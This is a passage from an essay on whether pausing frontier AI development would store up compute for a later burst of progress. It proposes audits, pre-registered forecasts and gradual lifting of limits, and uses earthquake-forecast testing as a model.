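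Regulators could produce better evidence. If a law imposed waiting periods on new models, they could assign 60 days to some and 90 to others at random, so that the shorter waits didn't go mainly to companies that were ready to restart. But at recent growth rates, the extra 30 days would make only a 25 to 38 per cent difference in effective compute. Because models vary so much, regulators would need a great many of them to detect an effect.

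### From a free chip to a better model

Verified compute disclosures would show where chips went during and after a pause, but the figure for idle chips would be a poor measure of how much compute had been stored up for research. Larsen and Dean define idle compute as spare chips, chips that are out of service and new equipment not yet in use. In their example, it makes up 7 per cent of the total both before and after they cut research. The stored chips are among those serving customers, so auditors would need to track chips that could be used for research but are being used for something else.

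Two results would count against the overhang argument here. Chips might return to research within six months of the end of a pause, but growth might not rise above its expected rate in the following year. Something other than chips would then be holding developers back. Or the chips might not return, because customers were willing to pay more for them. The stock would then be real but slow to release, and a later change in prices or government policy could still release it. If chips returned quickly and models improved in proportion, accumulation would pass the test.

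Auditors could misjudge how much usable computing capacity developers have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery, when they may not yet be in use, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months for installation. The usual count also measures how many operations chips can theoretically perform. According to Epoch AI, this total grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. If agents do much of the research after a pause, counting operations could understate the capacity available to developers.

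Historical records could also show how long new chips take to produce better models. Epoch AI has already matched chip designs to the frontier models trained on them to find each design's last use, and researchers could use the same data to find the first. They should measure the delay from when the chips begin running, not from when they are ordered, because developers could finish building data centres during a pause. Where possible, they should measure to the end of training, since companies often publish a model weeks or months later. A typical delay of about six months would make the fast release in the invented example realistic, while a delay nearer two years would support the slow one.

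### A forecast published before the pause ends

As with the nuclear tests, a baseline chosen afterwards could determine the result. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability guards against this in its forecasting experiments by fixing the region, period, magnitudes and statistical tests before the earthquakes happen. *Are Regionally Calibrated Seismicity Models More Informative than Global Models?* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2023) uses these rules to compare 19 regional forecasts with one global forecast for 2014 to 2021.

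The main score was the information gain per earthquake, which is the average advantage in log-likelihood, in the same unit as the 0.36 per pause calculated above. The best model for California gained about 1.0 over the global one, so it gave each earthquake roughly 2.7 times the probability that the global model did. The global forecast still ranked second in California, third in Italy and first in New Zealand, so a simple benchmark can be hard to beat. The test in Italy had only 11 earthquakes, and some models ranked quite differently than in an earlier test that included a 2012 cluster. Testing forecasts on a single AI pause would be an extreme case of this small-sample problem.

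It could still fix the main choices in advance.

| Element | Choice made before the pause ends |
|---|---|
| End of the pause | The first day on which developers may legally exceed the old limit in countries with 80 per cent of AI computing power |
| Stock | Audited computing power available for training at the start and end of the pause |
| Reference method | One published training recipe from the day the pause began |
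| Outcome | Growth in the effective compute of the best model over the next 12 months |
| Null model | Memoryless progress, at the rate forecast for that year without a pause |
| Verdict | A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 either way, and otherwise no decision |

Developers with more chips can let finished models work longer on each question, so a model could seem much better after the pause merely because its developer ran it for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing models with the same computing budgets, over a wide range of budgets, which would guard against this error.

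For the invented two-year pause, the memoryless forecast is ninefold growth in the first year and the accumulation forecast is 81-fold. If the combined forecast and measurement error has a standard deviation of a factor of two, growth above 52-fold would favour accumulation by at least 20 to 1, and growth below 14-fold would favour memoryless progress by at least as much. Anything between would be inconclusive. If one of the two forecasts is right, the test would have about a three-in-four chance of identifying it.

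The same test after a one-year pause would succeed only about one time in seven, because the forecasts would be 27-fold and ninefold, only a factor of three apart. If the error were a factor of five, which is quite plausible given present estimates of algorithmic progress, a typical result even after a two-year pause would favour the right account by only about 2.5 to 1. The forecast would be worth making only if developers disclosed, at least to auditors, how much computation their models used.

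Forecasters should also publish predictions for slow recovery and clustering, and for both a gradual and an abrupt end to the pause. Unlike a fault, a government can respond to a forecast. If it read a prediction of an 81-fold burst, it might phase out its ban, and the burst would then fail to appear because people had believed the forecast. Forecasters could practise first on changes in chip exports or waiting periods. Rong and colleagues tested the gap forecasts exactly as published, and anyone scoring an AI forecast should do the same.

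### Who has to prove what

Rong and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that all zones are equally dangerous, but they did not treat this as a refutation of the gap hypothesis, which they tested separately. Similarly, the lack of clear overhangs in other technologies does not prove that AI progress is memoryless. Each side needs evidence for the effect size its conclusion depends on. An opponent who says a pause would do net harm needs evidence that the catch-up fraction is large enough, and late months valuable enough, to outweigh the delay. A supporter who counts a five-year pause as five extra years of preparation needs evidence that the fraction is close to zero.

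Carlsmith thinks the case is particularly strong for "building the brakes", which means making restraint possible in case stronger evidence shows it is necessary. Anyone who admits that humanity might need to stop, but opposes preparing to, is in effect planning to fail in that situation. This is a good argument for inspectors, chip records and agreements on how to verify a halt, but a weaker one for stopping at any particular time. None of these preparations would create an overhang by itself.

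Waiting for better evidence also makes a pause harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. At those rates, a tenfold fall takes between seven months and about two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the permitted size of training runs, and unmonitored chips might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Regulators may have more time than these rates suggest, because Gundlach and colleagues found much slower progress in small runs than in large ones. But their small runs were far below the size of any dangerous model, so this is limited reassurance.

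Japan's earthquake committee treated the higher of its two probabilities as the safer one to emphasise. A high estimate of an overhang is similarly cautious when a government is planning how to end a pause, since preparing for a burst that never comes mainly causes some delay. But a high estimate could also persuade a government to reject a pause that would have helped.

A government that imposed a pause could measure what accumulates from the beginning and lift the limit in steps. Each step would be a small test of how quickly developers can use what has accumulated. If they reached the new ceiling within weeks, regulators could make the next step smaller or later. If they needed a year, regulators would have much less reason to hold them back.
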